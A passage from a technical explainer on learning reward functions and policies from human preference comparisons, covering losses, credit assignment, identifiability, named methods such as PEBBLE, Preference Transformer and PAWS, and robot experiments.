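If the expert prefers the first clip and the learning rate is 0.1, the score of each of the three moves in that clip rises by 0.027, and the score of each move in the other clip falls by 0.027. The gap between the clips' total scores grows from 1 to 1.16, and P rises to 0.76. This assumes the scores are stored in a table with a separate entry for every move. In a neural network, one update also changes the scores of similar moves elsewhere.

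Christiano and colleagues made one correction to this formula. The Bradley–Terry model implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but someone can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

In the example, this correction lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. It matters more when the gap between the scores is large. If the gap is 10 and the expert picks the lower-scoring clip, the uncorrected loss is 10 and the push on each score is almost 1. With the correction, the loss cannot exceed 3.0 and the push is below 0.001, so an accidental wrong choice has little effect. The drawback is that a correct choice also has little effect when the model is badly wrong about a pair.

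### Linear scores and the hinge loss

Earlier methods had far fewer numbers to learn. Akrour and colleagues described each trajectory by a list of features **u**, the fractions of time that the robot spent in different kinds of situation. The score is a weighted sum, **w** · **u**, and the algorithm finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{\mathbf w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u_i^{\text{better}} - \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u_i^{\text{worse}} \ge 1 - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

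The preferred trajectory should score at least 1 point higher than the other, and ξ measures any shortfall. The constant C sets how much shortfalls matter relative to the size of the weights. Without the first term, which penalizes large weights, the algorithm could widen any positive gap to 1 just by multiplying all the weights by the same number.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), measures how far d falls short of 1, where d is the preferred segment's total predicted reward minus the other segment's. If the totals are 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second, the loss is 0 when the expert prefers the first, so that comparison has no further effect on the reward function. The loss is 2 when the expert prefers the second. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as d grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

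A couple of dozen rankings were enough for this method on two small problems, driving a car up a hill and choosing doses in a simulated cancer treatment. But a linear score can use only the features it receives. If the delivery vehicle's only features are the number of moves and whether it arrived, the score can't learn to penalize cobbled streets, however many answers the expert gives. Wirth and colleagues note that designers usually had to define the features in advance, which takes expertise. Akrour and colleagues avoided this by grouping similar sensor and motor readings automatically.

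Deep networks removed the need for hand-made features. For Atari games, the network that Christiano and colleagues used took four consecutive screen images as input and learned features from them. This approach needed many more labels, about 5,500 human answers per game and 700 per simulated robot. Because such a flexible network can memorise the answers, the researchers held back about 37% of them as a check and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They acknowledged that a simpler model would have worked for the robots, whose true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs.

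### Spreading one answer over many steps

The update above solves the credit assignment problem crudely, by giving every step in a segment the same push.

If the expert prefers a six-move delivery to a ten-move one with a detour, moves that appear in both runs keep the same score because the increase from one run cancels the decrease from the other. The scores of all other moves rise in the short run and fall in the long run, even for the sensible moves that brought the vehicle back from its detour. Those moves recover only if they also appear in runs that the expert prefers. With enough varied pairs, the wrong turn ends up with the worst score, but a small set of comparisons may not be enough to distinguish it from the moves around it.

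Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the learned rewards for a robot arm closing a box. The standard model gave almost the same reward at every step, although the true reward varied considerably. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks gradually as the gap between the scores grows, from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so their explanation is not quite right. The gradient is also the same for every step in a segment, which probably matters at least as much.

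Taranovic and colleagues measured how much harm unreliable step scores can do. They learned a score for each step from 500 comparisons on each of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The score was an advantage rather than a reward, but they fitted it in the same way. They then trained policies to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better scores. The robots succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, depending on the network, when each action's weight came from its own score, and 78% of the time when it came from the total for the whole segment. The two approaches are identical for segments of one step. With individual scores, most of the drop in performance came as segments grew from one step to about 16.

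Their data suited the segment totals. Each recording came from one of four policies, ranging from poor to good, so the steps within a segment were of similar quality. The researchers expect totals to work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, such as a delivery with a single wrong turn.

### When adding up the steps is wrong

Summing step scores also assumes that a step is worth the same whatever happened before it. Wirth and colleagues note that this can fail when the expert knows more about the situation than the agent's state includes.

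Suppose the vehicle has to collect a parcel from a depot before driving to its destination, but its state contains only its current cell. The expert prefers runs that pass through the depot. An additive model can fit these preferences by rewarding each entry to the depot, and a vehicle trained on it may then drive in and out of the depot repeatedly. Adding "carrying a parcel" to the state would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

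Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the model use the context instead. They scored a segment by a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t, so arriving with a parcel can be worth more than arriving without one. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including later steps, so one striking moment, such as a collision, can dominate the score, as it may dominate a person's judgement. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes both numbers. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula becomes the ordinary sum.

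The researchers trained reward models on the same human answers and then trained agents on each model's rewards. The table gives average scores for the first two groups of tasks and success rates for the third.

| Tasks | Ordinary sum | Sum with memory of earlier steps | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
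| Robot arm | 73% | 69% | 75% | 79% |

Preference Transformer improved on the ordinary sum by a large margin in the mazes and a small one on the robot arm. For the hopping and walking robots, most of the gap came from one of the four datasets. Kim and colleagues trained the agent on r̂ₜ without the weight, so the weights affected behaviour only through the rewards the model had learned alongside them.

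Later tests, also on robot arms, likewise found little or no advantage for Preference Transformer. With 500 comparisons per task, Taranovic and colleagues measured an average success rate of 74% with it and 71% with an ordinary sum. With 200 comparisons per task, Gao and colleagues measured averages over eight tasks of 39% with Preference Transformer and 42% with the sum. Preference Transformer's rewards for closing the box varied more from step to step than the standard model's, but they still differed greatly from the true ones. A more flexible model can represent the right division of credit, but it must still learn that division from only one answer per pair.

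Gao and colleagues therefore added information from a demonstration. They measured the distance dₜ between each step in a segment and the most similar step in an expert's run, then gave closer steps more weight:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\kappa}}$$

A small κ concentrates the weight on the closest match, while a large one spreads it evenly. With one demonstration per task, average success rose to 69%. The other two methods had no demonstration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The method also requires someone or something that can perform the task, a requirement that comparisons were meant to remove. Good steps that look nothing like the demonstration, such as driving around a sheep the demonstrator never encountered, get little weight.

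### What comparisons cannot determine

Even an unlimited number of comparisons can leave parts of the reward function undetermined, such as its zero point when all segments have the same length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains undetermined for different kinds of comparison.

If the expert compares segments of every length and follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known error rate, the answers determine the reward of every possible step. The proof allows comparisons with an empty segment, whose return is 0, and these would fix the zero point of the reward. Asking an expert whether a move is better than nothing seems impractical, but comparing segments of different lengths also fixes the zero point.

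If the expert compares only complete runs from the usual starting points, the answers also fit any reward of the form

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same value at every starting point and 0 at the end. On the delivery grid γ is 1. Let Φ be minus the number of moves still needed. A move towards the destination then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away earns −1 − 1 = −2. Every run that starts six moves away and arrives gains the same 6 points, so comparisons between such runs cannot reveal the change. It is harmless, because the best route stays the same. A vehicle that shuttles between two cells still loses 2 points per cycle, since each step back cancels the bonus for the step forward.

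The scale of the rewards raises a different problem, because it is tied to how consistently the expert answers. Researchers often write the choice model with a temperature T, which makes answers more random as it rises:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)/T}}$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which an expert answers a pair correctly 90% of the time. Doubling T lowers this to 75%, and so does halving the difference in return. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which of the two happened. If an expert prefers the 44-point delivery to the 40-point one 73% of the time, a model with T fixed at 1 learns a gap of 1 point instead of 4, as if each move reduced the return by a quarter of a point. The true rewards with a T of 4 would fit the expert's answers equally well.

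An expert who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because the answers show only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring the sizes of the gaps between returns from mistakes relies heavily on people erring in the way the formula assumes. If a program always picks the trajectory with the higher return, cross-entropy keeps falling as the model scales up all its scores, so the final scale depends on the penalty on large weights and on when training stops.

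*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that learns a separate amount of noise for each language-model response. With such a model, comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward or the common scale of reward and noise. The paper proposes collecting judgements of single responses against two fixed standards. For deliveries, an expert might say whether each run is acceptable and whether it is excellent. These judgements determine both the zero point and the scale, but they bring back the problem that people's standards can drift.

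### Why algorithms normalise the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but the scale matters when the learned reward has to be balanced against something else, such as a second reward or a bonus for trying varied actions. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the training settings they used with the real reward.

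They also shifted the average reward to zero, a convention that doesn't recover the true zero point. Suppose half of the recorded moves are on ordinary streets, at −1 point each, and half are on brick streets, at −2. The average is −1.5, so after the shift an ordinary move earns +0.5, which would reward a vehicle for never arriving. The shift did no harm in these experiments because no run could end early.

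Learning from comparisons can be easier than learning to predict the size of rewards. In one test, a program gave the network each segment's true total reward, and the network learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

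### Checking the reward model against the expert

A low training loss shows only that the model fits the answers it has seen. A better check is to set some comparisons aside and see whether the model ranks those pairs as the expert does. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, expresses the agreement as one number. It is the score that helped practitioners tune the lunar lander's reward by hand. Muslimani and colleagues give the formula as

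$$\frac{A - D}{\sqrt{(A + D + X)(A + D + Y)}}$$

where A is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward function agree, D the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward function ties, and Y the number that only the expert ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If they agree on seven pairs, disagree on two, and the reward function ties one more, the coefficient is 5/√90, or about 0.53.

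The coefficient measures only order, and its value depends on which pairs are tested. A reward model that gives the delivery vehicle +1 per move instead of −1 would pass a test on three-move segments that stop short of the destination. On complete deliveries, it wrongly scores the ten-move run higher than the six-move run, at 60 points to 56. The test pairs should therefore include runs of different lengths when the agent can choose how long to continue.

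Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a loss called Soft-TAC. For a score difference d in favour of the expert's choice, it is

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha d) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{2\alpha d}}$$

where α sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. When α is ½, this is twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer that the expert did not give. The loss can never exceed 2, so a pair that the model ranks very differently from the expert has almost no influence. Under cross-entropy, such a pair keeps pushing at nearly full strength.

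The choice of loss made a difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and learned only the weight on the reward for progress along the track, keeping the other weights fixed. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, where the gradients from wrongly ranked pairs cancelled those from the rest. Soft-TAC gave 7.0, and agents trained with that weight averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. On the lunar lander, with 148 human comparisons, agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cross-entropy version did not include a correction for random answers. That correction also limits the influence of badly misranked pairs, so it might have achieved part of the improvement without a new loss.

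## How does the agent learn from the reward model?

The agent can learn from the reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning. It acts, the model scores each step, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the total score. Learning is difficult because the reward model is at first trained on only a few expert comparisons of clumsy behaviour, and it keeps changing while the agent learns from it.

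### Acting, asking and refitting at the same time

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel:

1. The agent acts, the reward model scores its steps, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's runs and sends them to a person to compare.
3. A separate program refits the reward model to the answers so far.

Training the agent, collecting people's comparisons and fitting the reward model all run at the same time. The agent's new runs provide clips for people to compare, their answers are used to refit the reward model, and the agent then trains on the refitted model's rewards. Because the model supplies the rewards, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience.

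The system collected labels fastest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for pairs of clips from an untrained policy. After T million steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2/(T + 2), so it fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model early but left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

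On Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model for a while before the agent began to learn from it, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained model. They also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels about the agent's current behaviour carried enough weight.

### Why a changing reward is hard to learn from

Suppose the first few answers about the delivery vehicle happen to favour clips on brick streets, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for each brick move. The vehicle learns to circle on brick. Later answers correct the reward to −2, but the vehicle's estimates of what it can earn from each cell still reflect the old reward. It has also almost stopped trying other streets, so it rarely gets experience of better routes.

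To limit the first problem, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which work relatively well when rewards change. They used on-policy versions, which learn from runs by the current policy and then discard them, so outdated rewards soon drop out. For the second problem, they adjusted a bonus that encourages the robots to vary their actions, the only setting of the learning algorithms that they changed from standard values.

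Discarding runs means that the agent needs a great deal of experience. This experience is cheap to generate in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari agent needed about $25 of computing, compared with about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Experience is much more expensive to collect with a physical robot.

### What the original system learned

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as a program's labels to equally efficient. With 1,400 labels from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

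The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of program labels, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 40% fewer program labels. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on program labels never matched those trained on the real score, although they improved substantially.

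Agents trained with human labels did better than those trained with the program's labels on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, the agent controls a four-legged walking robot. The researchers told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved useful, so the gain may owe more to these instructions than to the contractors' judgement. Enduro is a racing game in which an agent that tries random actions rarely passes another car. The program rewarded only changes in the score, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards passing. The agent trained with human labels even beat one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm.

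The agent probably failed on Qbert because of the human answers, since an agent trained on the program's labels eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the real score.

Every result with human labels on these benchmark tasks comes from a single training run. The other results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run, so the human advantage on Ant and Enduro is less certain than it appears from the curves. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

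The researchers taught three behaviours, including the backflips, without an existing reward function by comparing the trajectories themselves. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The evidence for these three behaviours is videos rather than scores. The car stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

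### Why labels have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues' agents did poorly when all the labels came from the start of training, as in the long, repetitive rallies on Pong.

The researchers think this happens because the agent's behaviour changes during training, so labels from the start capture only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so early comparisons mostly pair clips in which it loses a point with clips in which the ball stays in play. A reward model can learn from these that losing a point is bad, but it has little chance to learn that winning one is good. An agent that maximises this reward gains nothing by ending a rally. If labelling continues, someone will eventually compare a clip of a rally with a clip of a winning shot and choose the winning shot.

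A program gave the answers in this test, so human error can't explain the result. The same thing could happen on the delivery grid if the early clips show only collisions with sheep and aimless driving. The reward model may learn that sheep are bad, and the vehicle can then get high predicted rewards by standing in a corner and pushing against the edge.

### Can a new agent use the same reward model?

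A reward model that successfully trained one agent should in principle be able to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing a trained reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

One experiment trained a simulated two-legged robot to run. It varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse.

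McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels are the cause. When the first agent practises a lot, most of the clips show skilled running, and few show the transition from falling about to running. The first agent no longer needs guidance on that transition because it can already run, but a new agent does, and the reward model was trained on few examples of it.

Their second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner one. The first agent spent little time in the outer room, so few labels covered it, and the reward model sometimes gave very high rewards there by mistake. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. Different models tend to make different mistakes in places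 without labels, so averaging reduces the false rewards.

Averaging hardly changed the first agent's performance, so a researcher who tested only that agent could not have told a reliable reward model from an unreliable one. This matters little if the goal is one policy for one task, since the reward model can then be thrown away, but it matters more if somebody wants to reuse the model with a better algorithm or a different robot. The experiments don't show how common the problem is, because they used simple tasks and simulated labels, and extra practice had no significant effect on the grid tasks.

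### Getting more from each label by reusing experience

In 2021, researchers made the method much more efficient by letting the agent reuse old runs. Off-policy algorithms store the agent's experience and learn from it repeatedly, but each stored step carries the reward the model gave at the time. In the brick-street example, the memory would contain thousands of steps marked +0.5 alongside newer ones marked −2.

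Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. The old moves remain useful because only their scores have changed, not what happened on each street. The expert doesn't have to answer anything again, but the relabelling takes extra computation, which Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method's main limitation.

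Lee and colleagues also changed what the expert sees first. An untrained agent moves at random, so early clips are hard to judge and look much alike. Before asking any queries, they let the agent explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. A delivery vehicle would get a higher reward in parts of the grid far from its earlier positions, so it would explore more of the map. The expert's first pairs would then show different streets and obstacles rather than two vehicles making small movements near the start.

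On three simulated walking and running tasks, Lee and colleagues' method matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward with 1,400 labels. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method didn't match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. When Lee and colleagues added their two changes one at a time on a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly and exploration improved it further. These results are averages of ten runs, but a program gave the labels instead of people.

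In a few demonstrations, the researchers answered the queries themselves. They taught the hopping robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Neither group measured how reliably its robot performed the backflip, so the counts alone don't show how much more efficient the training was. In another demonstration, a robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it learned to use both legs when trained with 200 human answers.

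### Learning from recordings alone

Even when a method reuses experience, the agent still tries out actions, which may be too risky around people. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The reward model scores the recorded steps, and an algorithm computes a policy from the scored steps.

This brings back the danger from the Pong experiment, because nobody can correct the reward model after the agent's behaviour changes. Offline algorithms therefore usually discourage actions unlike those in the recordings. This makes the policy safer, but it can't learn a manoeuvre that no recording contains.

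*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a robot that moves through crowds. Its recordings came from a simulator, where the robot reached its goal on 76% of runs and hit a pedestrian on nearly all the others. A rule compared pairs of segments and preferred the one without a collision. If both or neither had a collision, it preferred the one with more progress towards the goal, and adjusted the strength of that preference by the time spent too close to pedestrians. The rule reduces labelling, but the designers had to choose the priorities and their strengths, which is much of the work that a human expert's comparisons were supposed to replace.

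### Scores for segments, decisions about steps

Most methods fit the reward model to comparisons of whole segments and then use it to score single steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes much of the trouble with credit assignment. Suppose the model gives a preferred three-step segment a total of 3. The steps could score 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −1 and −1, and both would fit the expert's answer equally well. In the second case, an algorithm that uses single-step scores would strongly imitate the first step and largely ignore the other two, although nothing the expert said supports treating them differently.

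Their method, PAWS, uses only the total. It learns an advantage function from the comparisons, adds up the advantages A in each recorded segment τ, and gives the segment a weight:

$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and every action in a segment gets that segment's weight. Formally, training maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

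The number λ determines how selective the imitation is. If two segments have totals of 3 and 2, the better one counts 2.7 times as much when λ is 1, and 7.4 times as much when λ is 0.5. A very small λ would make the policy copy only a handful of segments, while a very large one would make it copy good and bad segments almost equally.

Taranovic and colleagues set λ indirectly, by choosing how many segments should effectively count:

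$$\frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots + w_n^2}$$

With weights of 2.7 and 1, the two segments count as about 1.6 equally weighted segments. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers set this effective number to 10% of the data. That share worked best with 500 comparisons, but a larger one worked better with 50, probably because the scores were less reliable.

The table shows average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with ranges where the researchers tried two kinds of network.

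| How the policy learned | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings equally | 46% | 57% |
| Weighting each step by its own score | 40–44% | 63–67% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS | 51–52% | 78% |

With only 50 comparisons, weighting single steps worked worse than ignoring the comparisons. PAWS did not have this problem, but with so few comparisons it only slightly outperformed Preference Transformer, the best competing method.

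In another test, to isolate the mismatch, the researchers trained one advantage function on segments of 64 steps, then used it to weight shorter and shorter pieces when they trained the policy. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The advantage function was the same each time, so the drop must come from how they used it to train the policy.

A program assigned these labels based on how likely the best available policy was to take the recorded actions. This method fits the assumptions behind an advantage function well, so the test with human labels is important. In that test, ten people each gave 50 answers per task, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On opening a door, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and Preference Transformer 77%. On pressing a button, the rates were 57% and 55%, a difference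 well within the margin of error.

### Answers from other tasks

Every method so far needs new labels for a new task. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead reuse human labels from related tasks. Most of their experiments used 100 human comparisons from each of two or three earlier tasks and none from the new task.

Suppose an expert has compared deliveries on several maps, and the vehicle now has to learn a new one. The algorithm takes two runs from the new map and represents the difference between them as a point in an abstract space. It then finds pairs from the old maps whose differences play a similar role, and labels the new pair by a weighted vote of their labels. This label gets less weight if the old pairs disagree or if none of them resembles the new pair. The algorithm also starts the new reward model from the one it learned on the old maps. The agent then trains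 as in PEBBLE.

In simulation, agents trained this way did about as well as agents that received labels based on the new task's true reward, and sometimes better. When the old answers were about a different robot, success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Starting from the old reward model helped mainly early in training, and on several tasks agents without it eventually caught up.

Wang and colleagues found that preferred runs in the abstract space tended to make more progress towards the target and take a more direct path, and to a lesser extent they moved more smoothly. Such preferences probably apply to many tasks, though not all. On a sightseeing tour, for example, the copied labels would still favour the direct route, and there would be no answers about the tour to correct them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet handle preferences about qualities that the earlier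 tasks didn't involve.

### Physical robots and human answers

*PrefO2O* is one of several recent projects that test the resulting policies on physical robots. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences generates the labels from a known reward function because human labels cost too much. The projects that test on hardware differ in where their labels come from and where the agent learns.

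| Project | Robot | Source of the labels | Source of the agent's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Residual Reward Models* | Arm | Program | Simulator |
| Chen and colleagues | Wheeled robot | Written rule | Simulator |
| Wang and colleagues | Arm | People, on other tasks | Simulator |
| Torne and colleagues | Arm | People, on the same task | Physical robot |

Wang and colleagues' robot arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier transfer method, which matches raw trajectories, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the overall difference between 13 and 3 successes in 20 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance.

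*How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) also uses preferences to fine-tune a physical robot, which peels real produce. An attempt's success depends on an overall score that reflects human judgements of the peel's thickness, length and continuity.

Torne and colleagues ran the most detailed test with human comparisons on the same physical task, asking annotators to compare runs on separate qualities. They thought the on-policy algorithms that work in simulators needed too much experience for a physical robot, so they trained their policy on stored runs, each marked with its scores, and then used it to produce new runs for people to compare. As the robot got better at folding shorts, the annotators paid less attention to whether each fold had happened and more to wrinkles and alignment. Labels collected only at the start would have missed this, as they did in Pong.

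For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of policy on answers about which run was better overall. Across the four tasks, it succeeded 33% to 34% of the time, hardly better than the 31% from imitating the initial demonstrations. Adding the robot's own successful runs to those demonstrations raised the 31% to 37% without any comparisons. Training on separate answers about each quality worked far better, so asking which run was better overall may have been too ambiguous for these long tasks.

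How the policy used the scores also made a large difference. On a simulated task with two objects, Torne and colleagues' policy succeeded 84% of the time when it received the scores as an input. A policy that used scores from the same kind of reward model to weight its imitation, much as PAWS does, succeeded 18% of the time. Their weighting formula had no adjustable λ, so a few high-scoring runs may have dominated the training, and PAWS might have done better.

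## Can a policy be trained without a reward model?

A reward model is only a means of training a policy, and its errors carry over to the policy. Several methods skip the reward model and use the expert's comparisons to choose or adjust the policy directly. The first appeared in the early 2010s and worked only on small problems or with a great many comparisons. In 2023, researchers found a way to write the usual comparison loss in terms of the policy's probabilities, which made direct training practical for larger networks.

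### Keeping a probability for every policy

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed an expert two short runs from the same state and asked which was more like the behaviour the expert wanted. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over policies. After each answer, it raises the probability of policies whose behaviour is closer to the chosen run.

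To do this, it needs a distance between runs. Wilson and colleagues add up, step by step, how far apart the two runs' states and actions are. If d(τ, π) is the average distance between run τ and the runs that policy π produces from the same start, the probability that the expert picks τ₁ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \pi) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2, \pi) - d(\tau_1, \pi)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and σ allows for the expert's errors. If σ is 1 and a policy's runs are 3 units from τ₁ and 4 from τ₂, the formula gives 84%. If the expert then picks τ₁, the algorithm multiplies this policy's weight by 0.84. A policy with the two distances reversed has its weight multiplied by 0.16. At the end, the algorithm draws a large sample of policies from the distribution and uses the most probable one.

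The method learned good policies on four small control problems, such as balancing a bicycle and driving an underpowered car up a hill. For a swinging two-link robot, 25 randomly chosen queries were enough. But the answers came from a program that had access to a good policy and measured similarity with the same distance formula as the algorithm, which a human expert would not do.

The formula can go badly wrong if the expert judges runs by something other than their distance from the policy's route. Suppose the delivery vehicle's destination is three cells east and three cells north, and a policy drives east and then north, which is optimal. The expert compares two runs. The first goes north first and arrives. The second follows the policy's route until the last move, when it drives into a house and stays one cell short. The expert picks the run that arrived, but that run is 18 units from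 the policy's route, counted in cells, and the failed run is only 1 unit away. The algorithm would therefore treat the answer as overwhelming evidence against an optimal policy. Wirth and colleagues consider a meaningful distance hard to define in many tasks, particularly those with many state variables or with states that are not numbers.

### Ranking policies by their wins

An algorithm can also compare policies without a distance measure. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2013) proposes that one policy counts as better than another if its runs win more than half of their comparisons with the other's runs. An evolutionary algorithm creates a set of candidate policies, ranks them this way, keeps the best and generates new candidates from them.

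Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated how many runs a reliable ranking needs. To be 95% sure that a policy with a 60% win rate over another is really better, their basic bound requires about 185 runs of each. Seven candidates make 21 pairs to compare, and the next generation brings new candidates. The algorithm saves some effort by dropping a pair as soon as its result is clear, but it can't reuse the answers for new policies, because each answer only counts as a win for one particular policy over another.

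Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences. Suppose a reckless vehicle drives past a sheep and earns 44 points in nine runs out of ten, but hits the sheep in the tenth and earns −53. A cautious vehicle takes a longer route and always earns 42. An expert who always prefers the higher return will choose the reckless vehicle's run 90% of the time, although that vehicle's average return is only about 34.

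### Voting on the next action

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a model to predict which action is better in each state. The algorithm picks some states, tries every action in each one, and then follows its current policy. For example, if the run that began by going north beats the run that began by going east, the algorithm records "north over east" for that state.

Four possible moves make six pairs, and a separate classifier for each pair learns to predict the winner. The vehicle counts each prediction as a vote and chooses the move with the most votes. If north wins all three of its comparisons and east wins two, the vehicle goes north. Wirth and colleagues describe a variant that weights each vote by how certain the prediction is.

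Fürnkranz and colleagues see a ranking of actions as a compromise between scoring every action and identifying only the best one. An agent doesn't need numerical scores to act, but if its policy specifies only the best action, it can't tell which others are worth trying. Some of the data needed for ranking already exists in annotated chess games, where individual moves are marked on a scale from "blunder" to "excellent move" that orders them without measuring how much they differ.

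The number of classifiers grows from 6 for four actions to 190 for twenty, and a robot arm that can move by any amount has no finite list of actions to pair up. Preferences can also become outdated as the policy changes. If the vehicle currently gets lost whenever it goes north, the run that began with east may win the comparison even though north is the better move. That preference is wrong once the vehicle has learned to drive properly, so the algorithm collects new preferences after each change of policy.

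Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested policy ranking and action voting on a simulated cancer treatment, where a policy sets the dose each month for six months. A rule was used to compare the patients' histories. It ranked survival above death, and ranked one survivor above another if they did at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. In a version of the simulation with a higher survival rate, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than any other method, but scored no better on the simulation's numerical reward than a fixed or random dose. The researchers concluded that the reward did not express the real objective. In this case, though, a written rule could express it, and learning from that rule took up to 10,000 simulated treatments.

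### Writing the comparison on the policy itself

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer the segment with the better decisions. Its algorithm uses a result from maximum-entropy control to avoid recomputing the best achievable return V\* whenever the estimated reward changes.

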